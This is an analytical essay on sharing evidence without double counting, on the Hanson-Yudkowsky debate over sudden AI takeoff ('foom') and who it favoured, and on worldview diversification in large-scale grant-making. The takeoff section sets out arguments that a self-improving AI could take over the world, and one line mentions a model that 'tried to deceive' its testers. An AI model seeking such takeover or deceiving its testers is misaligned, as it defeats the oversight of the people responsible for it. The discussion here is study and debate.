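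Honesty alone didn't seem enough to Salamon and Rayhawk, since people can sincerely hold carelessly formed opinions. If people passed on only what they had checked themselves, groundless beliefs would stop circulating, but hardly anybody can check more than a tiny share of what they know. Nelson's idea offered a way to share the rest safely. Salamon and Rayhawk suggested that people separate "individual impressions", based only on evidence they had verified themselves, from "beliefs", which also include evidence from others' impressions.

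Salamon and Rayhawk wanted to avoid what they called circular evidence, the double counting that happens when people hear their own opinions back from others and treat them as new evidence. For example, a researcher moves from 10% to 25% on real evidence, and a colleague adopts the 25% out of trust. If the researcher then treats the colleague's 25% as new evidence, she counts the original evidence twice and ends up at 50%. The labels would prevent this, but Salamon and Rayhawk didn't test whether people could use them well. They said only that one of the two drew the distinction habitually and found it useful.

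Salamon and Rayhawk's post on likelihood ratios shows a limit of the labels. Suppose an employer thinks very highly of an applicant called Jack, and a referee says Jack is good but not exceptional. If the referee has worked with Jack for years, the employer should think less of Jack. But if the referee met Jack once, was impressed, and is holding back only because most people aren't exceptional, the employer should think *more* of Jack. In both cases the referee is giving an honest independent impression. The cases differ in how much of that impression comes from evidence about Jack and how much from a prior about people in general. Salamon and Rayhawk therefore advised people to exchange likelihood ratios instead.

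The research group avoided this difficulty only because all its members started at 10%. If one member had started at 25% and found nothing, their 25% would be an independent impression with no new evidence behind it. In alignment research, people start from very different priors, which makes an impression harder to use on its own. A likelihood ratio would be more informative, but few people could state one for everything they have read and thought about a subject over several years.

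In a comment on *The ethic of hand-washing*, Hanson called separate terms for direct and indirect evidence the post's most promising concrete suggestion. But he doubted that anyone could say where one kind of evidence ended and the other began. He gave the example of one person who recently looked up a fact in an encyclopedia and another who vaguely remembers looking it up long ago, and asked whether this would count as an impression or a belief.

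On Salamon and Rayhawk's definition, neither person has an impression, since neither verified the fact. Taken strictly, the definition would exclude most of what a scientist knows, including the result of every experiment that somebody else ran. Finney's version is less open to this objection because it excludes only the weight a person gives to others' *holding* a view on the question. A researcher can read a published test result, accept that the test happened as described, and still form their own impression of what it means. Some cases are borderline here too. If a report says a model "tried to deceive" its testers, it mixes an observation with its authors' conclusion, so a reader who accepts the sentence has deferred a little.

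Another commenter pointed out that some languages mark the source of a claim in their grammar. In Eastern Pomo, a language of northern California, a verb takes one of four suffixes that shows whether the speaker knows something directly, sensed it without seeing it, inferred it, or heard it from someone else. Four categories preserve more information than two, though each still has borderline cases.

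Whether evidence is independent matters more than whether it is direct. Two people who each read the same encyclopedia article have equally direct evidence, but together they have one source, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would count it twice. Someone who passes on a conversation with a witness nobody else has met gives indirect evidence, but all of it is new to the group. Salamon and Rayhawk warn in their post on likelihood ratios that the ratios must come from independent evidence, or people will talk one another into extreme beliefs. To prevent double counting, people need to say where their evidence came from as well as whether they deferred. Hanson's objection shows that two labels can't convey all of that, but with them the listener in the research group would still have known whether to be at 25% or 75%.

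The term was slow to catch on. Salamon backed "independent impression" in April 2008 but wrote "individual impressions" less than a year later. The EA Forum entry describes "very limited use or discussion" of the concept in the years that followed, and an earlier version lists just one further post from that period, by Kaj Sotala in 2012. People began using the distinction regularly only around 2017, during a dispute over how much to defer to others.

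## Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate on sudden AI takeoff

In November 2008, seven months after Finney asked for a name for independent impressions, Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long argument on the same blog about *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind within weeks or even hours, a scenario they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, a few earlier ones from June and a live rematch from 2011.

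By Hanson's summary, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it "friendly". They seemed to disagree most about the chance that one hand-programmed AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, suddenly and without warning. Hanson put this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Those are odds of less than 1 to 99 and more than 1 to 9, so moving someone from Hanson's position to Yudkowsky's would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 11.

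Both men knew Aumann's theorem. About a week into the debate, Yudkowsky remarked that two people who knew "disagreement is not allowed" kept disagreeing. He took this as a sign that the dispute rested on intuitions neither could easily put into words.

### Growth modes as a reference class

Hanson started from the history of growth, which he argued had been fairly steady for very long periods, with rare jumps to a much faster rate. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, quotes Hanson's dates and doubling times. Dividing each doubling time by the next gives the size of each jump.

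| Growth mode | Began | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | Brain size | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 2 million BC | Human population | 230,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | 4700 BC | Human population | 860 years | About 270 times |
| Industry | About 1730 | Economic output | 58 years at first, later about 15 | About 57 times |

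*Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's June 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, gives similar figures for the last change. World output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years, then began doubling about every 15 years.

Another jump of this kind would shorten the 15-year doubling time to about three months if growth sped up 57 times, or three weeks if it sped up 270 times. Hanson, who fitted growth curves to the record, expected a doubling time of between a week and a month. He thought the change itself would take a few years at most.

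The table also suggests when to expect the next jump. Foraging lasted for about nine doublings and farming for about seven and a half, and Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* notes that the industrial economy has now gone through roughly as many as farming did. Hanson concluded that the next jump was perhaps already overdue, and would be substantially overdue in another century.

This reference class contains only three jumps, or two if one leaves out the first, which compares the growth of brains with the growth of a population. If the next jump comes from the same distribution as the last three, it has a one in four chance of being the largest of the four and the same chance of being the smallest, so there is a 50% chance that it falls outside the range of the others. Hanson acknowledged this uncertainty when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series broke down, giving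 that a probability of between a quarter and a half.

The data are also rough. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a paper shared on the EA Forum, pointed out that people who model long-run growth, including Hanson, rarely measure systematically how well their models fit.

### Why Hanson expected no single winner

Hanson argued against the idea that a jump in growth could leave one group in control of everything. He imagined a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

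The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand. Yet the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

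Hanson drew a similar lesson from the growth modes. The first living things apparently wiped out every rival form of life, but the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely. He attributed the wider spread mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors, and expected leaks to limit the winner's lead in the next transition too.

Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart "flabbergasting". Engelbart's tools helped people work but didn't change their brains. Yudkowsky thought the first replicating molecule and the human brain were better comparisons, since each did take over the world.

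### Yudkowsky's argument from self-improvement

Yudkowsky's argument went roughly like this:

1. Natural selection and human thought both search an enormous range of possible designs and find the rare ones that work. He called anything that does this an *optimization process*.
2. Each discovery makes others easier to find, so progress can accelerate even if the process doing the searching stays the same.
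3. So far, the process mostly has stayed the same. Cats didn't redesign natural selection, and scientists haven't redesigned the human brain.
4. In the few cases where a product did improve the process, as with sexual reproduction and science, everything afterwards went faster.
5. An AI that understood its own code could redesign the very thing that does the designing, and the improved version could then do it again.
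6. Past growth curves all come from periods in which the process was nearly fixed, so they are a poor guide to what such an AI would do.

He compared the fifth step to pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially.

This doesn't guarantee an explosion. Yudkowsky said that a self-improving AI would either stay flat or foom, depending on whether it was above a certain threshold. In a simple model, an AI makes one improvement, and each improvement lets it find *r* more in the next round, so the total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … If *r* is 0.5, the total never gets past 2, but if *r* is 1.5, the tenth round alone brings about 38 improvements. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether *r* is above or below 1, and whether it stays there as the easy improvements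 run out.

Yudkowsky answered the objection that each step might take exponentially more work than the last by pointing to human evolution. He argued that selection pressure had stayed roughly constant and that each gain in intelligence hadn't needed exponentially more time. That is some evidence about the path from apes to humans, but it may not apply beyond human intelligence. He acknowledged that the whole argument was "still mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

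Hanson pointed out that Yudkowsky's account was a theory of history, so it could be tested against the historical record. It seemed to predict that human culture had brought a much larger speed-up than farming or industry, whereas Hanson thought the three speed-ups were similar in size. It also seemed to imply that writing caused the rise of farming, though few early farmers could write and writing did little for their crops. These are fair objections to the fourth step, but they don't refute the fifth, because none of those changes involved a mind that could rewrite itself.

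Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's curve appeared to predict the same doubling time whether the next big invention was a superintelligent AI or a series of pills that each added five IQ points. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, covering all the inventions that might come next. That answer is consistent, but it means even a perfect growth-mode forecast wouldn't show what to expect from a self-improving AI in particular. Hanson said the two estimates weren't yet obviously in conflict.

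### The weak inside view

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this on a mailing list three years earlier. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky thought a reference class had to be obvious before anyone had an answer in mind, as the class of other curriculum teams was for Kahneman's team. Hanson still proposed one, consisting of cases where somebody predicted an event they called unprecedented. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson could guess what that class would show, and asked why not use predictions by people whose names end in N.

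Hanson answered that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. The Good Judgment Project later gave this claim some support, though only on short-range questions.

In 2008 Yudkowsky described when he thought the inside and outside views each worked. He thought the inside view worked for a moon rocket, because engineers understand the parts precisely enough to calculate a flight nobody has ever made. He accepted that the outside view does better for student essays and building projects. When the underlying causes change, he thought the outside view fails too, and the best remaining option is the *weak inside view*, in which one thinks through the causes and draws only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments are lopsided.

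His example was Moore's Law, the steady exponential growth in computing power. He wouldn't have bet against anyone who extended the trend from 2008 to 2015. Extending it past the arrival of superintelligent AI was different, because human engineers had produced the trend. If minds that ran a million times faster replaced them, progress ought to speed up, although he wouldn't say by how much.

Yudkowsky wondered how often the weak inside view had beaten simple extrapolation, and couldn't think of a case where the two had clashed. So the weak inside view had no track record, and it is hard to see how it could get one quickly, since it is meant for rare events.

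Hanson disliked the contrast between deep causes and surface similarities. He preferred to talk about *abstractions*, descriptions that keep some details and ignore others. A description of a hammer's length and head weight helps in working out how hard it hits, while one of its texture and colour helps in judging it as a wall decoration. Neither description is deeper; they are useful for different questions. Hanson relied on abstractions from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades, whereas Yudkowsky relied on ones he had largely worked out for himself.

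Yudkowsky answered that people know a hammer's weight matters in a toolbox because they can picture carrying it. He argued that anyone who groups AI with farming has likewise already made a causal judgement about what AI is like. He also said that someone could predict Socrates will die from drinking hemlock either because other people who drank it died, or by knowing what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method would have worked even for the first person who ever drank it.

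Hanson and Yudkowsky both had a point. Hanson's concepts had passed more tests, but those tests involved economies made up of people, and someone still had to judge whether an AI rewriting itself was similar enough to such an economy for his concepts to apply. This is a version of the reference class problem, and more data on past economies wouldn't solve it.

Hanson had another reason to distrust new theories about the distant future. In a post from the second week of the debate, reprinted in *Our Thinking*, he described psychological research suggesting that people think about distant events more abstractly and are too confident about them. In one study, students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory if they expected the experiment to happen further in the future. He admitted that a bias towards a view doesn't make the view wrong. The bias would also affect confidence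 in growth modes.

Hanson's case also mixed outside views with deference. The growth modes were an outside view that anyone could check, but he deferred to most older AI researchers when he accepted "at face value" their opinion that hand-programmed AI was many decades away. A reader could reasonably accept one part and reject the other.

### Reference class tennis

By 2010 Yudkowsky was frustrated with people who used the phrase "outside view" to end a discussion. A LessWrong user called taw had argued that readers should dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion because it belonged with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, which taw said had never come true. Hanson's growth modes gave a quite different forecast. Yudkowsky called this back-and-forth *reference class tennis* and offered a class of his own to show how easy it was.

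| Player | Reference class | Past cases | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Failed prophecies | No transformation |
| Hanson | Jumps to a faster growth mode | Humans, farming, industry | The whole economy speeds up |
| Yudkowsky | Basic changes in how optimization works | The origin of life, the start of human design | A break that past trends badly underestimate |

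Each reference class sounds reasonable, and each supports what its author already believed. Yudkowsky observed that people could tell which comparison was right only after the event, and until then he preferred to reason directly about causes. But this doesn't avoid reference classes, since a sceptic can always treat his causal reasoning as one of many "confident theories about the future" and ask how the others turned out.

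Yudkowsky's main complaint was that the outside view's good reputation came from tasks like student essays, where past cases are about as similar to the new one as they are to each other, so it makes sense to predict from them alone. Hanson's June 2008 post had warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next jump as an exception, and had said that people favour inside views partly to show off what they know. Yudkowsky argued that experiments on homework couldn't justify ignoring arguments about self-improving AI.

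Hanson called this unfair in the comments. He said he had spent far more time than most people answering Yudkowsky's arguments, and had never claimed that a single projection settled the matter. He also said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to end discussions, but maintained that he had in this post. Yudkowsky was right that evidence from student essays doesn't transfer to superintelligence. But Hanson could say that a type of argument has a poor record without refusing to hear it, and the length of the 2008 debate suggests that he did.

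### Speed, lead and content

Hanson and Yudkowsky both forecast growth that would be very fast by ordinary standards, though people often remember the debate as fast against slow. Hanson expected a long build-up, followed by an economy that doubled every month, which would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Foom would be faster still. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting gradual change, with inventions building on each other over decades or centuries. That may describe the build-up, but not the growth he expected after it.

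They disagreed more sharply about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky noticed that the AI systems of 2008 had very different designs, and expected an improvement to one to be of little use to another. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many forms and then converge on a few, which makes improvements easier to share.

Underlying this was a disagreement about what human-level AI would require. Yudkowsky thought that roughly ten deep insights, or possibly just one or two, separated it from the AI of the time. He guessed that a mind as capable as a person's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer. Hanson thought human-level AI would require a large amount of accumulated content. He admired Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering millions of facts by hand.

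Foom requires both rapid progress and a lead that rivals can't erase by copying. A handful of insights could make progress very fast, but if rival labs learned of them within weeks, no single lab would pull far ahead.

### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself. It reached a superhuman level in three days and became the strongest version yet. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, saw evidence for his side on all three questions. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and the program got better. A single lab had built it from a simple design, without components from a wide market of suppliers. And within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far beyond the level of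 any human. Yudkowsky said he would have lost money betting against that speed, so reality had been more extreme than his own position.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He thought that doing most of the work in an economy would require combining such tools in very complicated ways, so finding another was little evidence of whether a few would be enough. He suggested looking instead at how complex the most broadly capable systems turned out to be.

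Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky called the result decisive. If the result was 1.5 times as probable under Yudkowsky's view as under Hanson's, it would take about six independent results of that strength to reach the likelihood ratio of 11 that separated them in 2008.

Language models soon provided the broader systems Hanson had asked for, and the evidence from them is mixed. Their basic design is fairly simple, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. But companies train them on a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content, and use vastly more computing power than a 2008 desktop had. In the same 2017 reply, Hanson estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too long.

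### Later attempts to score the debate

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn searched roughly 700 pages of the debate for predictions that could by then be checked. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, which turned out to be a dead end, and on AI arriving before *emulations*, computer copies of scanned human brains. Hanson did better on three other points: AI designs converged, mostly on a single type called the transformer; improvements to one system now often help others; and progress has depended heavily on computing power. 1a3orn put Hanson slightly ahead and credited his use of economic ideas that were already well tested.

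The total depends on which predictions one counts and how one reads them. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objects that the scoring relies on readings of Hanson's statements that he wouldn't have accepted. Yudkowsky has claimed that simple systems like GPT-3 proved him right, but 1a3orn couldn't find a clear prediction of that kind in the text.

The score is also weaker evidence for Hanson's method than it appears. Following his own advice, he guessed that emulations would arrive first, because trends put them two to six decades away and most older AI researchers thought hand-programmed AI would take many decades. By 2026 AI was far ahead. His method worked badly for predicting which technology would arrive first, though it worked well for predicting how technologies spread.

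Writers in 2026 have mostly stopped judging who won the debate, but they still argue about foom. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) makes a sceptic's case about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI in a loop. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) defends the forecast that it will bring superintelligence by 2030. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) reports that nearly every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about this possibility, and doubts that it should be.

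Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. By that standard, Hanson and Yudkowsky were both right early about the direction. In 2008 both took seriously the idea that machine intelligence could transform the world, and they disagreed mostly about speed and scale.

### The position in late 2026

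AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that automation would expand each lab's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a few years. Using AI to develop AI is much closer to the loop in Yudkowsky's fifth step than anything Engelbart built. But people are still part of the loop, and no AI has overtaken the rest of the world in weeks. Hanson would expect this, but so would Yudkowsky if AI is still below the threshold, so it does little to settle their disagreement.

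The gap between competitors is more informative. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied. In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, which anybody can download, was about three months behind the best closed ones. Ideas and methods evidently spread quickly, as Hanson predicted, which counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that improvements would stay within one project. Both comparisons cover only released models, and the leading labs have stronger unreleased ones.

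Hanson's growth forecast remains untested, since the world economy isn't doubling in weeks or months. No one knows whether AI research would speed up or run into diminishing returns once it no longer needed people. The answer also affects how large a lead could become. If the leading lab's output doubled every year, a three-month head start would put it about 19% ahead of a rival. If it doubled every two weeks, the same head start would put it about 90 times ahead, and rivals would have very little time to copy anything.

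## Worldview diversification in grant-making since 2016

Funders have to spend money before anyone settles disputes like the one between Hanson and Yudkowsky. By 2016 Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for work on AI risk, global health and farm animals. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained why it didn't fund only the most promising of these.

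Karnofsky uses *worldview* to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. A worldview mixes beliefs about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty, which can be hard to separate. *Worldview diversification* means putting substantial, though not necessarily equal, amounts of money behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible.

### The case for a single ranking

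Karnofsky started with the case against diversifying. A leading malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns aimed at food companies could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If that gives each hen two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's will think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. Someone who values it a hundredth as much will think they do 100 times as much good, and someone who thinks hens don't matter will think they do no good.

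One of the two causes is probably far better than the other, since it would be a coincidence if they were roughly equal. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but a charity that achieves nothing isn't ruined in the same way. A funder who only wants to do the most good on average therefore has a reason to give all its money according to one worldview.

Suppose a funder has $100 million, a 90% credence in worldview A and a 10% credence in worldview B. A dollar spent on A's causes does 1 unit of good if A is right, and a dollar spent on B's causes does 100 units if B is right. Money spent on the wrong worldview does nothing. The expected good from a dollar is therefore 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units for A and 0.1 × 100 = 10 units for B. If the funder ranks all causes together by expected good, B's causes get all the money, even though the funder thinks B is probably wrong.

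But returns usually diminish. Karnofsky's rough guess was that giving ten times as much to causes like farm animal welfare or AI risk would do only about twice as much good. The last column below applies that guess at every scale and assumes the original figures hold for a budget of $10 million.

| Division of the $100 million | Expected good with steady returns (millions of units) | Expected good with diminishing returns (millions of units) |
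|---|---|---|
| All to A | 90 | 18 |
| $90 million to A, $10 million to B | 181 | 117 |
| $3 million to A, $97 million to B | 973 | 204 |
| All to B | 1,000 | 200 |

Dividing the money in proportion to credence does badly in both columns. Diminishing returns justify giving A only about 3% of the budget. Karnofsky conceded more generally that if one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better than the rest, that difference probably outweighs diminishing returns.

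His own example used a smaller gap, with one of ten worldviews five times as good as each of the other nine. If ten times as much money does only twice as much good, putting all the money into the best worldview does 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while spreading it evenly does 5 + 9 = 14. The expected-value argument for diversifying therefore works only if the worldviews are fairly close in value.

Karnofsky thought the worldviews were close once he allowed for doubts about the whole method of calculating expected value, which he admitted were hard to model formally. He had these doubts partly because intelligent people who knew the arguments for each worldview still rejected it. Giving weight to their disagreement is a form of deference, so his judgement was an all-things-considered one.

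### Different units, opposite answers

The table also assumes that both worldviews measure good in the same units. Open Philanthropy explained why this matters in a January 2018 update. Suppose, using the update's hypothetical costs, that $1 improves 1,000 years of chicken life and $500 improves one year of human life by the same amount. Suppose also that a funder has a 90% credence that a chicken matters a millionth as much as a person, and 10% that it matters a hundredth as much.

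If the funder counts in human years, a chicken year is worth 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.001 on average. A dollar spent on chickens is then worth about 1 human year, which is 500 times the 0.002 human years from a dollar spent on people.

If the funder counts in chicken years, a human year is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 100, or about 900,000 on average. A dollar spent on people is then worth 0.002 × 900,000 = 1,800 chicken years, compared with 1,000 for a dollar spent on chickens. Spending on people now does more good per dollar, although the funder's credences and costs haven't changed.

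Open Philanthropy found it more intuitive to count in human units but knew of no clear principle for choosing which units to use. It called worldviews *incommensurable* if the units of one cannot be converted into those of the other. It also pointed out that some people favour a human-centred worldview because they distrust speculative calculations about moral weight. Using such a calculation to overrule them assumes they are wrong.

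One way around the problem is to treat worldviews as though they belonged to different people who must share the money fairly. Karnofsky imagined these people making an agreement before they knew how rich each would be. They might agree that anyone who ended up vastly richer than the others would fund everybody's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. On his estimate, a rich person who kept a tenth of the money for their own cause would still achieve half as much for it as if they had kept it all, while the others would gain a great deal.

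This argument doesn't need a common unit, but it relies on an agreement that nobody made, and the agreement's appeal depends on who takes part. Someone who thinks humanity's survival is at stake may think half the possible progress is far too much to give up. The agreement also doesn't settle which worldviews are plausible enough to include.

Karnofsky's practical argument has held up better. He argued that a funder with staff in several fields can expand quickly in any of them if its views change, and he called this option value. Alexander Berger, now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, spent years on its global health work. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he writes that he was at first sceptical of his colleagues' work on AI. The organisation had been funding that work since 2015 anyway, so it had grantees and experienced staff when AI began to advance quickly. A funder that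 had put all its money into AI in 2015 might have had more grantees and experienced staff, but it would have needed to be sure much earlier.

Karnofsky recommended worldview diversification only to large funders. He didn't think it made sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, because their money wouldn't run into diminishing returns.

### How the split has changed

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had no formula for dividing money among causes. It funded each cause until returns seemed to fall steeply or the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. In a 2018 update, it proposed dividing the money into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. At least 50% would probably go to "long-termist" buckets, which aim to improve the long-run future, largely by reducing catastrophic risks. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", mostly through GiveWell, which recommends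 cost-effective health charities. Policy work and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year.

Credence was only one consideration. The update gives an example with 80% credence in one worldview and 20% in another whose opportunities, if it is correct, are 1,000 times as good. According to the update, there would be an argument for giving the second worldview more than 20% of the funding, but not the nearly total share that a single ranking would imply. Staff would write down their preferred splits and discuss the differences, and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, would make the final decision. One stated reason for favouring long-termism was that the people who seemed most knowledgeable about such questions tended to favour it, so the split also reflected some deference.

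In the update, Open Philanthropy also wanted to leave room for exceptional grants. Suppose a treatment for a rare disease would do 1,000 times as much good per dollar as the usual health grant but, by the funder's ranking, less than half as much as campaigns for hens. A funder that used only that ranking would give the treatment nothing. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it.

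Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, linking the new name to its growing work with donors other than Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, 2025). *Worldview Diversification*, the organisation's current account of its method, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive worldview. The organisation considers incommensurability the most compelling reason to diversify, whereas Karnofsky had listed expected value first. It generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, without a precise formula, and accepts that this won't do the most good by any single standard.

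That change of emphasis avoids the problem shown in the table above, because a funder who rejects a common unit can't say that B's causes do 100 times as much good as A's. But it also makes the split harder to check. Two funders could agree about every fact and every moral argument and still divide their money very differently, and no calculation could show which of them had made a mistake.

AI safety's share has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. AI safety received about a third of the just over $1 billion the organisation directed in 2025.

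AI safety's share for 2026 is less certain. In September, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion this year, which would make AI safety about half. But it has also committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, so AI safety and GiveWell alone would use up the total. Timing may partly explain this, since by the end of November it had funded only about $373 million of grants from the GiveWell commitment.

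The GiveWell commitment has changed even faster. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving planned to commit $175 million for 2026, which it thought would roughly equalise its own cost-effectiveness threshold and GiveWell's. In July 2026 it raised the figure to $1 billion and halved the good it required from each dollar spent on global health. A health grant now has to save a year of healthy life for every $100. On November 30 it promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028.

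*$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) attributes this increase mainly to Moskovitz and Tuna wanting to spend faster. They also expect other donors to arrive soon, which makes it sensible to fund good projects now and help charities prepare to grow. Neither reason implies that anyone has become more confident in the global health worldview.

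Dalva objects in *Eric Dalva's quick takes* that, on a wide range of beliefs, donations to causes such as AI or biosecurity would have a much higher expected return over ten years. If that is true, it settles the matter under a single ranking but not under worldview diversification, because people who accept the global health worldview may reject the comparison.

### The exchange-rate problem

Nuño Sempere (2023) argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed budgets can produce worse results than necessary by the standards of both worldviews. For example, a funder might give an animal welfare team and an AI safety team the same fixed budgets every year. The table shows what an extra million dollars would achieve for each team.

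| | Animal welfare | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 hens helped | 2 years of research |
| Second year | 40,000 hens helped | 5 years of research |

The funder moves no money in the first year, and so acts as though a year of research is worth about 50,000 hens. The implied rate falls to 8,000 hens in the second year because the available grants have changed, even though the funder's values are the same.

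Suppose the AI team gives the animal team $1 million in the first year and gets $1 million back in the second. The animal team gains 100,000 hens and then gives up 40,000, while the AI team gives up two years of research and then gains five. Together they help 60,000 more hens and pay for three more years of research. This is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The argument works even if hens and research can't be measured in a common unit, which makes it harder for supporters of worldview diversification to dismiss.

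Sempere aimed his argument at a simple model in which each area must spend the same sum every year, and said that Open Philanthropy's method was probably more sophisticated. Open Philanthropy could save money in the 2018 buckets for later, which solves part of the problem. The AI team could keep its $1 million until the second year and gain three years of research without any trade. But the animal team has its best opportunities first, so it benefits only if someone lends it money.

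In its 2018 update, Open Philanthropy also considered trades, such as a deal that would give long-termist buckets more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing turned out to be above some level, and near-termist buckets more if it was below another. Open Philanthropy was "quite unsettled" about how to find such deals in practice. Berger's 2026 letter describes trying to equalise the return on the last dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas", which would remove the inconsistency wherever staff can make the comparison. But Berger also writes that some budget decisions between worldviews are still zero-sum.

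A foundation has practical reasons to leave some trades unmade. Specialist staff know the grants in their own field but not those in others, and stable budgets let them plan and hire. Frequent transfers could do more harm than good. Sempere accepted that research into better comparisons might not be worth its cost, but guessed the cost would be under $10 million, very little for a foundation with tens of billions.

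### Parliaments and bargains

One way to allow trades is a *moral parliament*, in which imaginary delegates represent each worldview, typically with seats in proportion to the funder's credence in it. If the delegates decided by majority vote, worldview A in the first example would have 90% of the seats and could take all the money, the opposite of the result under a single ranking. Parliament models therefore usually need bargaining or another rule that protects minorities.

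Bargaining can avoid the waste that Sempere describes, but there is usually more than one possible deal. Suppose each team has $1 million to spend in each year of his problem, with the returns in the table above. Without trading, they help 140,000 hens and fund 7 years of research. If the animal team spends both teams' money in the first year and the AI team spends it in the second, they help 200,000 hens and fund 10 years of research. A tough negotiator for the animal team could also demand part of the second year's money, until the result was 224,000 hens and 7 years of research, while one for the AI team could push the result to 140,000 hens and 11.2 years.

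Sempere objects that the outcome of bargaining can depend on things like negotiating skill or stubbornness, which have nothing to do with what is valuable. A fixed rule avoids this, and Open Philanthropy mentioned one called *minimax relative concession*. Each side's concession is the share of its largest possible gain from trade that it gives up, and the rule picks the deal that makes the larger concession as small as possible. Here, it picks 200,000 hens and 10 years of AI research. The animal team could gain at most 84,000 hens over the result without trading, and under this deal it gives up 24,000 of them, or 29%. The AI team could gain at most 4.2 years of research and gives up 1.2, also 29%. Any other deal would make one side give up a larger share.

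The rule doesn't need a common unit, because it compares each worldview's outcome only with that worldview's own best and worst outcomes. But someone still has to set the starting budgets, and a worldview that starts with more money will usually end up with more.

Sempere would prefer the funder to decide how much a result in one cause is worth compared with a result in another, and use that rate everywhere. This would also prevent missed trades. But he acknowledged that nobody could yet do it well, because estimates were fairly advanced for global health but at an early stage for animal welfare and very rudimentary for work on the long-term future.

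A defender of worldview diversification can reply that there may be no true exchange rate between causes. A person can care about animals, people alive today and future generations without having a settled rate between them. This is a good reason not to invent a precise number, but it doesn't justify turning down a trade that does more for every one of those causes.

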